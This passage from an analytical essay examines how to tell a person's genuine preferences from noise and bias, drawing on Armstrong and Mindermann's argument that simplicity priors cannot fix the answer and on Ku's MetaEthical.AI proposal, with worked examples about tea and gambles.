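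Deliberate randomizing resembles the rule with a coin, one of the three readings of a 90% choice rate. Evidence of a separate source of randomness would support both, but it would not be enough to show that the person values variety. A brain could have a mechanism for varying its choices, perhaps because unpredictability helped its ancestors, without the person caring about variety. More direct evidence would be that Ana was willing to pay a little for someone to toss a coin for her, or that she objected when we removed the variation.

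### Simplicity does not separate wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest account of a person's behaviour won't be the right one in these cases.

They divide a person into a *reward function*, which specifies what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases. They assume an observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, and ask which combination of planner and reward function produces that behaviour. If Ana always takes tea, at least three combinations fit her behaviour.

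| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Do whatever she wants most | She wants tea |
| Do whatever she wants least | She wants coffee |
| Take tea, whatever she wants | She wants nothing in particular |

More observations can't help us choose between the three combinations, because all three predict the same behaviour in every situation. Any reward function will fit that behaviour if we pair the function with a planner that produces it whatever the reward.

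Preferring the shortest description gives little reason to reject any of these three combinations, because each is nearly as short as a combination that fits can be. We can get the person's behaviour from any combination that fits by running its planner on its reward function, and a short program can then construct each of the three from that behaviour. For the first, the program assigns a reward of 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else.

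An account that gives a person the opposite values is also about as short as the sensible one. Suppose the best description of Ana is that she likes tea but habitually reaches for coffee. If we reverse the sign of her reward function and have her planner reverse it back before doing anything else, we get a description that predicts the same behaviour but gives her the opposite values. The new description is longer by only two minus signs.

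Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible account is longer than the three simple ones because it has to specify the person's biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's errors would have to include facts like these. Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of the argument a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative reasoning. The results about short descriptions also depend on the choice of programming language, as any measure of description length does.

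Their theorems concern behaviour, while Ku's proposal also examines the brain's internal workings. This helps against the third combination, because a brain that compares two drinks before it chooses is doing more than following the rule "take tea". But it doesn't help against the second. If some neurons fire faster for tea than for coffee, their activity could represent how much Ana likes each drink, if her brain picks the one she likes most, or how much she dislikes each, if her brain picks the one she dislikes most. Her smile when she tastes the tea doesn't show which is true, because an account on which she acts against her wishes can include the smile.

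Ku's criterion of instrumental rationality requires an algorithm's choices to serve its utility function, so it excludes the second combination. But the criterion is what Armstrong and Mindermann call a *normative assumption*, one that observation can't supply. It also favours the first combination even when the person makes mistakes, just as charity could lead us to interpret Ana's slips as what she wanted.

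People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some normative assumptions, and hope that a few of these will be enough for a machine to work out the rest from data.

### What to do with several algorithms

If several algorithms fit the evidence, one could keep only the preferences they share, average their values, or choose the most charitable algorithm. The table applies each rule to Ana's gamble, assuming that the two accounts of her caution are the only candidates. The average gives the accounts equal weight, and $1 is worth 1 in both.

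| Rule | $8 or the gamble | $9 or the gamble | $11 or the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep shared preferences | Gamble | No answer | $11 |
| Average the utilities | Gamble | Gamble | $11 |
| Prefer the account with the most accurate beliefs | Gamble | $9 | $11 |

The most cautious rule is to keep only the preferences that all the remaining algorithms share. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this rule, saying that data reveal a preference only if every model that fits the data implies it. But the rule may give no answer about the choices where Ana most needs one, and adding one strange algorithm to the set can eliminate every shared preference. This happens if, on that algorithm, she wants the opposite of what she pursues. The rule therefore works only if something else has already removed the absurd candidates.

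A helper who can't tell what a person values still has to act, and may have no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that no option is safe if no reward function can be ruled out. Whatever the helper does, there is a reward function under which the person loses at least half of the largest loss possible across all actions and reward functions.

Averaging always gives an answer once the weights are set, but as in Oesterheld's method, the weights depend on prior probabilities that someone has to choose. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that the calculation is undefined without priors for the planners. If the weights reflected only simplicity, each account and its opposite would get similar weights and largely cancel out, leaving Ana with almost no preferences.

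The average also depends on the scale of each utility function. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, a person chooses between $1 for certain and a 1 in 20 chance of $20. The utility of x dollars is x^α, and α is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.4. The sure $1 is better whenever α is below 1, which is 60% of the time. On their scale, $1 has a utility of 1 for every value of α, and the gamble's expected utility is about 0.05 higher on average. But multiplying a utility function by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents. If we rescale each function so that $20 always has a utility of 1, the sure $1 is higher by about 0.05 on average instead.

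Response times could fix the scale in a case like this, because a bigger difference in utility should lead to a faster choice, but only if the different values of α were tastes that the person had at different times. If the values of α are rival descriptions of a single brain, each description has its own units, and the person's choices can't be used to compare them.

Choosing the most charitable algorithm gives a definite answer without averaging, but it treats errors as preferences. In the table, this method assigns Ana a real dislike of risk, because that makes her beliefs about the amounts accurate. Choosing the algorithm that makes her most rational wouldn't decide between the two accounts. In Khaw and colleagues' model, her choices are the best she can make with her noisy impressions, so she is rational on both.

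This rule works worst when the noise is largest. If de Hollander and colleagues are right, showing the gamble first makes a person bolder with small stakes and more cautious with large ones. Anyone interpreting her choices charitably would have to conclude that what she wants depends on the order in which she saw the options.

### Can a person's own standards tell noise from taste?

Ku's method instead simulates and combines continuations of a person, and noise will change some of them. A simulated Ana might come to prefer coffee because of a chance event in her brain, and giving that simulation the same weight as the others would let accidents shape the result.

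In the discussion under *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku calls such changes distortions, meaning any changes in values that do not come from satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria. She expects noise, biases and mere associations to be examples. Continuations with fewer distortions count for more.

This works well for the agent whose favourite drink has a 1% chance of switching at each step. After 100 steps, 63% of its continuations have switched at least once. These switches aren't based on any of the agent's standards, so continuations with a switch get less weight, and the agent's original taste gets most of the weight.

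A commenter objected that "One person's bias may be another person's taste" and asked how Ku could tell them apart. The commenter also thought that people's distortions are much of what makes them unique, so removing them might make everyone alike.

Ku replied that the person's own higher-order criteria determine where the line falls. Her examples were cases she expected the definition to cover, not part of the definition. She doesn't think any norms apply to all agents, and she expects people's criteria to overlap a lot but differ in subtle ways. Two people who share a norm can still end up with different values if the norm depends on each person's starting point.

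The objection is therefore less damaging than it sounds, because Ku can agree with it. If Ana enjoys leaving her choice of drink to chance and Ben regards his own inconsistency as a failing, the same kind of randomness can be part of Ana's values but a distortion of Ben's. A definition based on the physical source of the noise could not make this distinction.

However, the rule covers only changes in values during the simulation. Suppose Ana likes tea because she associates it with her grandmother's kitchen. This liking is already part of her algorithm, so the rule does not count it as a distortion. If she formed the same association in a simulated future, it would count as one unless her standards approved of it. Ku can defend this difference by saying that the rule is meant only to correct for influences the simulation introduces, not to identify everything irrational about a person.

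For the same reason, the rule can't determine whether Ana's caution about gambles is a taste. The noise in her impressions of money changes her estimates, not her values. If Ku's criteria select the algorithm with a utility of x^0.8, they mistake her caution for a taste, and that mistake can persist without changing any continuation. Ana's higher-order preferences might correct it. If she learned that she turned down good gambles because she misjudged the amounts, she might want to stop. But she might also decide that she likes certainty, and two algorithms that explain her caution differently could predict different decisions.

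The higher-order criteria also have to come from the same brain, so they may be as noisy as the choices they are supposed to judge. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which some participants changed their minds about the rational answer to a puzzle about gambles after hearing an argument for one of the answers. Other research found that people's judgments of their own values could depend on the order of the questions. Ku would assess a doubtful criterion by the person's other criteria, or by the criterion itself. That can resolve the doubt if most of the criteria are stable and agree. But if Ana thinks on Monday that her taste for certainty is wise and on Tuesday that it is timid, we first have to decide which judgment was noise.
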